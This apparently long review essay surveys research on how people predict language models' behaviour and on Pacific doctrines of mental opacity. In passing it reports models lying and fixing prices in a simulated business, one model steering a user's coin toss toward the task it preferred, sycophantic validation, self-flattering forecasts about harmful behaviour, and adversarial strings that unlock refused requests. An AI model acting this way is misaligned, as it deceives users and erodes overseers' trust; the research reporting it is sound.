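Schröder and colleagues tested whether models follow the meaning of a story or its wording. In 2023 another team had reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and reworded each to look similar but mean something else. For example, they changed "to shame him" to "to shave him" in a scenario where a man cuts off a local elder's beard. They had 374 people in the United States rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and asked four models to rate both.

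| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People rated shaming the elder at −2.94 and shaving him at 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at −3.90 and −3.82. People rated a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and one to free rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81. Training on human choices did not make Centaur noticeably better than Llama at matching people's ratings.

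Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise by similarity of text rather than meaning. Their results show this for four models that were already old by 2026, and the two that changed their ratings more also stayed closer to people. A newer model might detect every altered word. But the study also shows that agreement with people can be misleading. The models matched people almost perfectly on the original scenarios, and a user could not have told from those scores that the models might be responding to familiar phrases.

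### Whether more training makes models less like people

Developers now train many language models to reason through problems, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a correct answer or a finished task. This training doesn't favour human methods. Other neural networks have learned through reinforcement learning to play chess and Go better than any person, without seeing any human games.

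In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of 208,021 people taking part in hundreds of experiments and measured how well models from three families predicted each response. Base models nearly always did better than their post-trained versions. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These gaps are small but have grown with newer models. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

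The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Post-trained models also give less varied answers, but this could not fully explain the losses. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and other details didn't help it predict that person. But post-training doesn't have to make models less humanlike. Centaur, which was further trained on human choices, predicted people in new tasks better than it did before that training, by 0.28 standard deviations.

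A model that reasons less like a person may still be easy to predict. If a problem has a correct answer and the model usually finds it, someone who knows the answer can predict the model well without imagining any human bias. This is something like Dennett's intentional stance. Prediction is harder when a task has no single correct answer, or when the model finds a way to score well that its developers didn't intend.

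Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could make models less like characters from human text. Developers expanded post-training considerably during 2025, and their view did not seem to Marks and colleagues to become less useful, though they did not measure this. They cite mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches new abilities. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another, small models seemed to acquire new skills from training on difficult chess puzzles.

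### Predicting decisions from stated beliefs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. For example, a model that gives a patient a 40 percent chance of kidney disease may or may not act as though the chance were 40 percent. They used three settings: deciding whether to screen patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked the models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases per setting, some about how likely something was and others requiring a decision.

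Many of the decisions had a threshold that could be calculated. Suppose a bet wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, so to maximize its expected points, a model should take the bet whenever *p* is above one third. A model that estimates *p* at 0.4 should accept. It should also recommend a test if told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, because the threshold is the same.

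Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate a single number for each case, which they treated as the model's belief and used to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, this method ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A single stated probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Weaker models were much less consistent, and often needed better odds to accept the same choice when it was framed as a bet.

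A user can predict some of a capable model's decisions by asking how likely it thinks something is and working out what it would decide given that answer. This resembles predicting where a person is going from what they want and believe. But the same model can form different beliefs on different occasions. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder checked, about half the variation in stated probabilities for a single case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write before giving the probability. The decisions they studied were also one-off answers to questions, not long tasks. Smolin and Wilder caution that whatever plays the role of belief in a model may work quite differently from belief in a person.

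### What models say about themselves

Asking people about their perspective usually works better than imagining it, but a language model's explanation of how it works may not be accurate. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's Claude models added numbers such as 36 and 59. One route inside the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one, an explanation it had probably learned from human writing. Someone who imagined doing the sum herself would correctly predict the model's answer but not its method, and so might expect the wrong kinds of mistake.

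In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether models can at least predict their own behavior. They ran nine tests on twelve models, counting some models twice because they ran them with and without extra reasoning. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then asked each model to predict its own results in different situations, such as different exam subjects.

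A model can only know something special about itself if it differs from other models, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of its behaviour was its own. They calculated

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between the model's results and the average results of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that random noise in the measurements would allow. If the other models predict it as well as anything could, *r* equals *c* and the share is 0. The share was about 0.04 for a test of ability, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 for tests of whether a model follows company rules while carrying out a task with tools. The exact figures depend on which models one compares, and some of what is specific to a model may be impossible for it to report.

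| What Blandfort and Pawar used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation with what it did |
|---|---|
| Its own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own forecast, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
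| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's forecasts about itself were no better than its forecasts about AI agents in general, and they fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. In the terms of the older debate, the models seem to apply a theory of how AI assistants behave rather than introspect. Larger models did not clearly do better. A model's estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for itself than for AI agents in general, so its claim that it wouldn't do something is weak evidence that it won't.

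This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results. They asked models about patients and werewolves and used the answers to predict decisions about the same cases, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models about their own habits across many situations. A person can likewise give a sound opinion about a patient but misjudge how often she herself gives in to pressure.

### Where imagining a person helps

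The evidence that imagining a person in the Assistant's position helps predict a model's behaviour is strongest for tone and expressed emotion. Claude models express distress when users repeatedly ask for harmful content, and joy when the models solve a difficult programming problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward such language, and note that it sometimes makes a model perform worse. A user could predict these expressions by asking how she would feel in the model's place, whether or not the model feels anything. There is also some evidence that the method predicts moral judgements in familiar cases, and which other traits a model will develop when training encourages one.

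Simulation has much less support as a way to predict language models' mistakes. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered no, and then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues reply that an author may give a character a false line because the author doesn't know better, so a model can make such errors while still portraying a humanlike character. That may be true, but like the wrong-inputs reply to Saxe, it could explain almost any mistake afterwards, and it doesn't help a user predict one. Simulation also wouldn't lead a user to guess that some strings of apparent nonsense can make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

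Imagining one typical person also gives little idea of how much answers will vary. Madden describes studies in which a model's repeated answers clustered more tightly than people's did, and closer to the correct answer. So even when a model gives the typical human answer, the spread of its answers can be a poor guide to the spread of people's, and vice versa.

Mental simulation may be least reliable when a model carries out a long task on its own. In tests of rule-following, one model's behaviour was a poor guide to another's, so even a good idea of how assistants generally behave wouldn't help much. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Someone could have predicted this by imagining a ruthless manager, but only if she knew to imagine that character, and the assistant's usual good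 manners would have suggested a different one.

A model can also behave in ways that don't fit the character's position. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which the user tosses a coin to decide which of two jobs to give the assistant. Heads meant a probability problem of the kind Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The researchers stopped the message just before the result and let the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time, while its base model typically gave the two about equal chances across many versions of the test. A person who imagined being the assistant would expect it to refuse the second job, but she probably wouldn't expect it to influence the toss, because she would imagine the coin in the user's hand.

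## How people predict what a language model will do

Someone who imagines the coin in the user's hand is picturing the assistant as a person sitting across a table. People also picture pets, cars and storms as human, more in some circumstances than in others.

### When people see a mind in a thing

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, named three conditions that make people more likely to attribute humanlike minds to things. One is that knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply. A robot's humanlike shape, voice or gesture is enough to bring that knowledge to mind, according to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*. A chatbot has no face, but it writes fluently in the first person and apologises for its mistakes.

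People are also more likely to see a mind in something when they want to understand and predict it, especially if they are anxious about what it will do, and when they lack company. A lonely person who is about to follow a chatbot's medical advice meets all three conditions.

The theory doesn't settle whether people simulate the thing or apply a theory to it. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* notes that people draw on knowledge of both themselves and people in general, and that they can use it either way. The wish to predict leads people to rely more on a human model when they find a thing hard to predict, even though it may be hard to predict because it doesn't work like a human.

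Many users also have mistaken ideas about how chatbots work. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites studies in which users confused generating an answer with searching for one and misunderstood what a chatbot stores about them.

### From one answer to the next

Most users learn what a model can do by asking it a few questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines what people conclude from a single answer. Participants saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets used to test models, and the team collected almost 19,000 before-and-after estimates.

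Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. To find out which pairs did change them, the researchers trained a small language model called BERT on the survey data. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, BERT told them apart 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a rule that used only whether the first answer was correct. By BERT's estimates, people who see a model get a chemistry question wrong doubt that it understands metabolism, but seeing it get a question about a television sitcom right doesn't change how well they expect it to do arithmetic.

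These would be sensible inferences about a person, but they can fail for a model. Meta's Llama-2 correctly answered an economics question about how much of their income people spend. People who saw this became more confident that it could work out

((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

Llama-2 gave the wrong answer to a question whose correct answer is −3. It worked out where one soccer player would end up after a series of swaps, but failed an almost identical question about her teammate.

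A made-up example shows how a careful user can make this mistake. Suppose she thinks that any problem-solver is either strong or weak. Strong ones solve 60 percent of hard problems and 95 percent of easy ones, while weak ones solve 10 percent and 50 percent. She doesn't know which kind a new model is, so she gives it a 72.5 percent chance on an easy problem. Then she watches it solve a hard one. Strong solvers do this six times as often as weak ones, so she now thinks the model is strong with probability 6/7, and puts its chance on an easy problem at

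6/7 × 0.95 + 1/7 × 0.50 = 0.89

Suppose a user who requires 85 percent confidence before handing over a job has seen a language model solve hard problems. She will now give it her easy ones. But if the model solves about two thirds of all problems, whether or not people find them hard, it will fail about one easy problem in three. She applied Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly assumed that a solver who can do hard problems can nearly always do easy ones, as people usually can.

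### Why a better model can be a worse choice

A model can do everything another model can, and more, and still serve its user worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits might give it ten arithmetic questions and get ten right answers. The second model seems good at mathematics in general, so she might give it ten questions of each of the three kinds, and it would get the ten single-variable questions wrong.

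How much this matters depends on how harmful a mistake would be. As with the bet on kidney disease, the user should use the model when she thinks its chance of being right is above a threshold. If a wrong answer harms her α times as much as a right one helps her, that threshold is α / (1 + α), which is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99.

Vafa and colleagues measured how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models. Their scoring gave more weight to wrong answers as the threshold rose. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows four of the models.

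| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues suggest that a few good answers from a large model make people overconfident about the rest. The evidence for the reversal is weak, though, because the scores in the last column are very close together. The expectations were also BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing one answer, whereas real users of GPT-4 would have seen many.

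### What is hard for people

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The adults solved 67 percent of the problems on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82 percent. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

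The researchers then asked 911 people to solve ten problems each and to estimate, for a small reward, the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. Another 222 people made the same estimate about a randomly chosen person.

| | A random person | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 64% | 80% |
| Estimate for the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Estimate for the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
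| Actual average | 67% | 82% |

On average, people were nearly right about ChatGPT, but they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell by about 3 points for every 10 extra points of human difficulty, half as fast as the estimates for a random person. People may have predicted ChatGPT much as they would predict a person who is very good at mathematics, because the most optimistic tenth of those judging a random person gave estimates that fell at almost the same rate as those for ChatGPT. The slower fall therefore may not show that people partly allowed for the difference between ChatGPT and a person.

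Participants also saw whether ChatGPT had solved another problem, then revised their estimate for a hard one. A success raised their estimates more if the solved problem was difficult for people. The researchers calculated that solving a problem that 80 percent of adults fail raised estimates about 13 points more than solving one that nobody fails. A failure lowered estimates more if the problem was easy for people, though this effect was about half as strong.

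This resembles the false consensus effect, except that people project difficulty instead of opinions. The participants solved each problem before judging it, so they could have relied on how hard they found it or on a general idea of which problems are hard. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these.

### All or nothing

In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux let participants learn from experience. In each of 60 rounds, participants gave a problem to either a person or an AI and found out whether their choice had solved it. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. People solved 78 percent of the grade-school problems and 23 percent of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

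Giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI was the best choice, and would solve 14.4 of the 20 on average. Giving all of them to the AI would solve 13.2, and giving all of them to people would solve 10.1. Yet in one version of the experiment, 34 percent of participants gave every problem to the AI.

Feedback doesn't necessarily correct this mistake. Suppose a participant gives the AI only the hard problems and sees it solve far more of them than people do. If she believes that whoever is better at hard problems is also better at easy ones, she will give it the easy ones too. Another participant who starts with a low opinion of the AI and gives it nothing will never learn that she was wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI can settle on using it for everything or for nothing, but never on the sensible split.

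People may also reject a useful system because its mistakes look strange. In a field experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw real errors made by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a reply about where to install the seat and a reply about baby food are equally useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw the more humanlike errors, 49 percent chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the stranger ones. Few people in either group went on to use it (3.3 and 1.3 percent, respectively).

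Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction to strange errors as a mistake, because such errors are weaker evidence of poor ability in an AI than in a person, and most of this chatbot's answers were good. But avoiding a system whose mistakes people can't foresee could be reasonable when a mistake would have serious consequences, even if the system is usually right.

### Names, wording and confidence

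The share of participants who gave everything to the AI depended on how the researchers presented it. The 34 percent had used an AI called Morgan, with a humanlike logo and replies that appeared as if someone were typing them. When the researchers called the same AI a "black box" and avoided describing it in human terms, the share fell to 15 percent, and the share who chose the best split rose from 55 to 73 percent. These figures come from only 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 showed the same fall in all-AI choices but no increase in the best split, perhaps because many participants misjudged which problems people found hard.

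Humanlike language in articles about AI seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 Americans answer questions about AI before and after reading about it. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think", and others read the same article reworded to mention only the models' mechanisms. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on matters such as whether humans will lose control of AI. Articles warning of catastrophe did change readers' views, so the experiment was able to detect a shift.

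The two results are compatible because Hou and colleagues measured opinions after one reading session, while Dreyfuss and Raux measured what people did with an AI after 60 rounds. Lin also cites studies in which humanlike features of a chatbot's interface changed users' judgements of its accuracy and risk.

Confident wording may have a similar effect, because people often treat a speaker's confidence as a sign that he knows the answer. This works with people to the extent that they feel less sure when they are likely to be wrong. But a model can sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Even stating the model's confidence explicitly may not help much. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies in which people worked with AI on tasks such as classifying images, and found that showing people the AI's confidence did not reliably help them do better than the human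 or the AI alone.

### Expecting a verdict and getting comfort

People don't always expect an AI to behave like a person. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) compared what people expect from an AI with what they expect from other humans when asking the same question. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. Some questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers wrote other questions to hint at a wish for reassurance.

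Some participants said what kind of support they would mainly expect if they put the question to an AI, and others said what kind the person asking was mainly seeking. For the questions that hinted at reassurance, 58 percent of answers about AI named comfort or validation, compared with 94 percent of answers about the person asking. For the Reddit questions, the figures were 54 and 68 percent. The remaining answers named information or advice.

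The two groups answered differently worded questions, which could account for some of the gap. In a further test, however, participants judged what the writer of a message wanted, and the main difference between conditions was whether the researchers called it a "message" or a "user message to an AI". Participants again expected more information and practical help from an AI.

Cheng and colleagues prompted language models to rate, from 0 to 1, how much a user was seeking validation, and the average rating was above 0.72. They argue that models follow the norms of conversation between people because developers trained them on such conversations. If so, a woman who asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to miss her sister's wedding may expect a neutral judgement and receive the reassurance a friend would give. She might then take "you did nothing wrong" as objective. Cheng and colleagues cite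 an earlier study in which flattering replies had a worse influence on people who saw AI as more objective.

Imagining a sympathetic friend would have given this woman a better forecast.

### Whether people get better at it

Experience with a model helps only if people draw the right lessons from it. In an older experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and they did not fully learn its strengths and weaknesses. Similarly, participants who gave everything to Morgan had up to 60 chances to notice that the AI was no better on easy problems than on hard ones.

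Explanations can make matters worse. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had combined. It compared how well people did with an AI's help against how well the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better, and separated the studies by whether participants learned the correct answer after each case.

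| What participants received | Result, in standard deviations | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's explanations, but not the correct answers | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| The AI's explanations and the correct answers | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

People who saw explanations but never found out whether the AI was right did worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better, would have done alone. Those who also learned the correct answers seem to have done better, but the interval includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave people the correct answers, and none compared groups that differed only in this, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The studies also measured how well people performed with the AI, which is related to how well they can forecast its answers but isn't the same. The pattern is still plausible, because an explanation can make a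 wrong answer more convincing, and people can only learn which explanations to trust by checking the answers.

Telling people where a system fails may save them some of the work of finding out. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people labelled reviews, birds and satellite images with an AI's help. Describing how the AI behaved on certain kinds of item improved their results with the reviews and the birds. With the satellite images, the descriptions seemed to help only at the start, perhaps because people then learned the AI's weaknesses on their own.

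Descriptions of a model's behaviour have to come from testing, since models are bad at predicting their own behaviour. According to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, they also underestimate how hard questions are for people, so a user can't rely on a model to tell her how the questions it finds hard differ from the ones she does.

People should make some of these errors less often as models improve. A user who expects every answer to be right will be wrong 18 times in 100 with a model that solves 82 percent of problems, and twice in 100 with one that solves 98 percent. But she may be no better at telling which answers are wrong. The experiments that measured people's forecasts most directly used GPT-4 and older models, so they can't show whether people are now better at predicting failures.

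In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people who assume that the problems humans find hard are also hard for an AI are slow to adopt it while it improves, because its failures on easy problems make it look less able than it is. Once it is good enough overall, they start using it for everything, including tasks that people still do better. By then its mistakes may be too rare for users to learn what kinds of problems it gets wrong. A user who checks a hundred answers from an AI that is right 98 percent of the time will find only about two mistakes.

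## Trust in societies that hold other minds to be unknowable

The people in these experiments were willing to guess what someone else was thinking or would do, but in many Pacific societies people say that it is impossible, or extremely hard, to know what another person thinks or feels. The anthropologists Robbins and Rumsey (2008) called this the doctrine of the opacity of other minds in their *Introduction* to a set of articles on the subject. Anthropologists have also reported versions of it from Maya communities in Mexico and from parts of the Arctic.

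Robbins and Rumsey asked whether people could get along without assuming that they can reproduce one another's thoughts in their own minds. Many people in the Pacific seem to say yes, at least when they talk about their lives. If they are right, the members of a community can trust one another without imagining themselves in one another's place, as the sender in the trust game does with the receiver. But people may not act on what they say about other minds. Robbins and Rumsey allowed that all humans may have the capacity for mindreading, even if some societies discourage people from talking as though they had it.

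### Words and blame in Samoa

The anthropologist Alessandro Duranti studied the *fono*, a village council in Samoa where orators speak on behalf of chiefs. The psychologist Mayer (2012) retells one of Duranti's cases in *Opacity of other minds, empathy and 'mindreading' in Samoa*. An orator called Loa announced that the district's Member of Parliament would visit. Chiefs and other important people from seven subvillages gathered and waited, but the politician never came. One of the two highest-ranking orators then proposed a heavy fine for Loa. Nobody defended Loa by saying he had meant well. The council discussed only the effect of his words, which had inconvenienced important people and made them lose face.

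An orator can get into trouble even if his words were accurate when he spoke. Another orator spoke in support of his chief's decision to take the same politician to court. When the chief later gave in to pressure and changed his mind, a senior orator reprimanded the orator who had supported the decision. This arrangement lets a chief change his opinion without losing face.

In such a council, a public announcement binds the speaker much as a promise would, whatever he privately intended. Duranti (2015), in *The Anthropology of Intentions*, argues that promising in the modern sense came to Samoa with the translation of the Bible, when missionaries took a verb for announcing something publicly and used it to mean "to promise" as well.

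Apology can also work without anyone judging the culprit's feelings, because someone else can apologize on the culprit's behalf. After a serious crime, the culprit's chief may perform a ceremony called *ifoga*. He and his companions sit in the sun before the offended family with baskets of stones and firewood, the materials for an earth oven. They are symbolically offering to be cooked and eaten if the family won't forgive.

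Samoan children learn early not to expect others to guess what they mean. Elinor Ochs, who worked in the same village as Duranti, compared Samoan families with middle-class Western ones. Western mothers often guess at a toddler's unclear words and let the child confirm or reject the guess. Samoan caregivers seldom do this, and the child, as the person of lower rank, has to make herself understood. Caregivers have the child repeat their words instead, and by the age of three they expect her to carry messages word for word.

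The treatment of high-ranking speakers also shows that Samoans can take an interest in what someone thinks. In the council Duranti studied, the two highest-ranking orators usually said "I", and the others cared about what each of them thought.

### Confession among the Urapmin

Robbins did fieldwork among the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea. When he asked them what someone else was thinking, they often reacted with something close to fear or disgust. He felt as if he had asked them to spy on a person doing something shameful in private.

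Sincere speech was so rare among the Urapmin that they had a special procedure for one kind. A woman who wanted to marry a man first "called his name" to another man, who had to agree to hear it and confirm it officially. She found it hard to ask, and he felt ashamed to listen.

Protestant Christianity then required the Urapmin to confess their sins. They tell several stories of people who nearly killed themselves out of shame after confessing publicly, or after someone else confessed for them. Even pastors and deacons try to distance themselves from what they hear in confession.

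Robbins argued that the Urapmin's struggle with confession is evidence about their earlier habits. If they had always spoken sincerely and listened for the intentions behind one another's words, confession should have come more easily. But he admitted that the struggle might only reflect what their institutions allowed people to say. Mayer adds that a listener doesn't need to guess at the mind of someone who is confessing sincerely. He thinks the Urapmin have trouble with minds that are suddenly exposed, not with reading hidden ones. Mayer's explanation fits the stories better, since people who felt shame at confessing must have understood what they were revealing.

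### What people know and don't say

Mayer reviewed reports from ten communities and found that none of the anthropologists defended the strongest reading of the doctrine, which is that people in these societies don't work out what others think.

Mayer's own interviews in Samoa also count against it, though he spoke to only a handful of people. One woman described seeing a neighbour who often weaves mats walking towards her house, and correctly guessing that the neighbour wanted pandanus leaves. Another told him that she wasn't interested in what other people were thinking. But when her Australian boss, who had known her for years, asked her more casually, she said she sometimes wondered whether her husband thought about other women.

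Her two answers suggest a second reading, that people guess at others' thoughts but don't think it proper to voice their guesses. Bambi Schieffelin found that the Bosavi people of Papua New Guinea interpret one another's behaviour and feelings but don't consider these interpretations a fit topic of conversation. Once a person has stated a wish aloud, others can pass it on, provided they quote it and name the speaker. Duranti suggests that people avoid such talk partly to protect themselves, because someone who publicly claims to know what another person wants may have to answer for it, as Loa did for his announcement.

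On a third reading, the doctrine concerns who has the right to speak for a mind. When Rupert Stasch asked the Korowai of Indonesian New Guinea why someone had done something, they often replied with a phrase meaning "herself her thoughts". Stasch takes this to mean that a person's actions come from her own thinking and that she has authority over that thinking. But the Korowai answered many of his other questions by stating people's motives, and they were quick to say that others thought badly of them, even without evidence.

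The second and third readings can both be true, and their importance may vary from place to place. Neither explains how people arrive at the guesses they keep to themselves. The woman who expected her neighbour to ask for leaves could have imagined being a weaver, or she could have relied on knowing that the neighbour wove mats.

### Samoan children and the hidden toy

If the doctrine affects how people understand one another, and not just how they talk, children who grow up with it might be slower to understand false beliefs. Callaghan and colleagues (2005), in *Synchrony in the onset of mental state reasoning*, gave children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand the same version of the Sally and Anne test. They concluded that children in all five countries pass at about age five. But the Samoan sample was small, with 18 of 25 four-year-olds failing and 13 of 18 five-year-olds passing.

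*Synchrony in the onset of mental state understanding across cultures?* (Mayer and Träuble, 2013) reports a very different result from a much larger Samoan sample. A child hid a toy insect under one of three cups and left the room. A second child moved the toy to another cup and then had to point to where the first child would look for it. Mayer's thesis reports the results for 288 children.

| Age | Children | Share who passed |
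|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 56 | 30% |
| 6–7 | 86 | 45% |
| 8–9 | 90 | 54% |
| 10–11 | 37 | 57% |
| 12–14 | 19 | 68% |

A child pointing at random would pass a third of the time, and one choosing at random between the two cups that had held the toy would pass half the time. So even the eight- and nine-year-olds' success rate is weak evidence that they understood the question as the researchers meant it.

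Mayer suspected the wording, because the Samoan verb he had used for "look for" can also mean "find", and the first child would find the toy under the new cup. So he asked another 55 children, aged four to eight, which cup the first child would touch first. Only 20 passed, and most of those who failed pointed to the cup where the toy really was. When he gave the new version to 18 German children aged four to six, 17 passed.

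The difference between Samoan and German children seems real, but the doctrine may not be its cause. People on the Micronesian island of Yap also say that other minds are unknowable, yet 22 of 26 five-year-olds there passed a similar test in 2009, compared with 3 of 17 three-year-olds. Samoan adults usually give children orders and don't invite them to play guessing games, so the test may have seemed strange to the children. Twelve-year-olds who carry messages between households and know whom to obey probably have some idea that people can be mistaken.

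### Accidents and failed attempts

How people assign blame is another test of how much they consider intentions. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, presented stories about physical harm, poisoning, theft and forbidden food to 322 people in ten societies. People in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine judged deliberate harm much more harshly than accidental harm. Herders in Namibia and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji judged the two about equally harshly in most cases. The other six societies fell in between.

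In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that the researchers gave too little detail about life in each place to interpret the answers. He thought that more detail would make it doubtful whether the scores could be compared at all.

*Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (McNamara, Willard and colleagues, 2019) compared Yasawa villagers in Fiji, who hold that other minds are opaque, with North Americans and with Fijians of Indian descent, who also value family ties highly but don't hold this doctrine. Participants judged stories that stated what each person knew and wanted, so nobody had to infer it. Some stories described accidents, in which a person caused harm without meaning to, and others described failed attempts to cause harm. Participants rated each act from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely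 good). The table shows how much the ratings of two kinds of act differed from the ratings of accidents.

| Group | Failed attempts | Successful deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawans (151) | 0.20 better | 0.29 worse |
| Indo-Fijians (219) | 0.85 worse | 1.36 worse |
| North Americans (561) | 0.50 worse | 0.66 worse |

Only the Yasawans thought an accident was worse than a failed attempt. But they still rated deliberate harm worst of all, so they didn't ignore intentions. They may also have doubted that the accidents were innocent. When McNamara and colleagues asked whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident, the Yasawans' average answer was close to the middle of the scale. People on Yasawa believe that sorcery can cause illness and death, and the researchers suggest that this may lead them to suspect hidden intentions behind apparent mishaps. If so, they judged accidents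 harshly partly because they suspected bad intentions.

A second experiment tested whether Yasawans could give intentions more weight. Before judging each story, 72 villagers listed either thoughts or actions that God or the local ancestor spirits would want or not want from them. Those who had listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse than those who had listed actions did, and nearly a point more deserving of punishment. The lists had little effect on 132 Canadian students. McNamara and colleagues conclude that villagers can use information about intentions but normally pay less attention to it. But the task also asked whether God would punish people for their thoughts, which might have made the villagers' judgments harsher by suggesting that a bad intention deserves punishment even when it does no harm.

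Outcomes can also matter for reasons unrelated to blame. In Madagascar, people say that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that the same people understood whether someone had done wrong on purpose, including in cases of incest. These people were considering both who was to blame and what incest would do to their society.

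### What people rely on instead

A Samoan who doesn't want to guess at a man's wishes can still predict much of the man's behaviour from his social position. Samoans distinguish *āmio*, behaviour that comes from a person's own impulses, from *aga*, behaviour that suits his social role, and they expect adults to put *aga* first. To the extent that adults do, people can predict a man's conduct in council better by knowing that he is an orator than by guessing what he feels.

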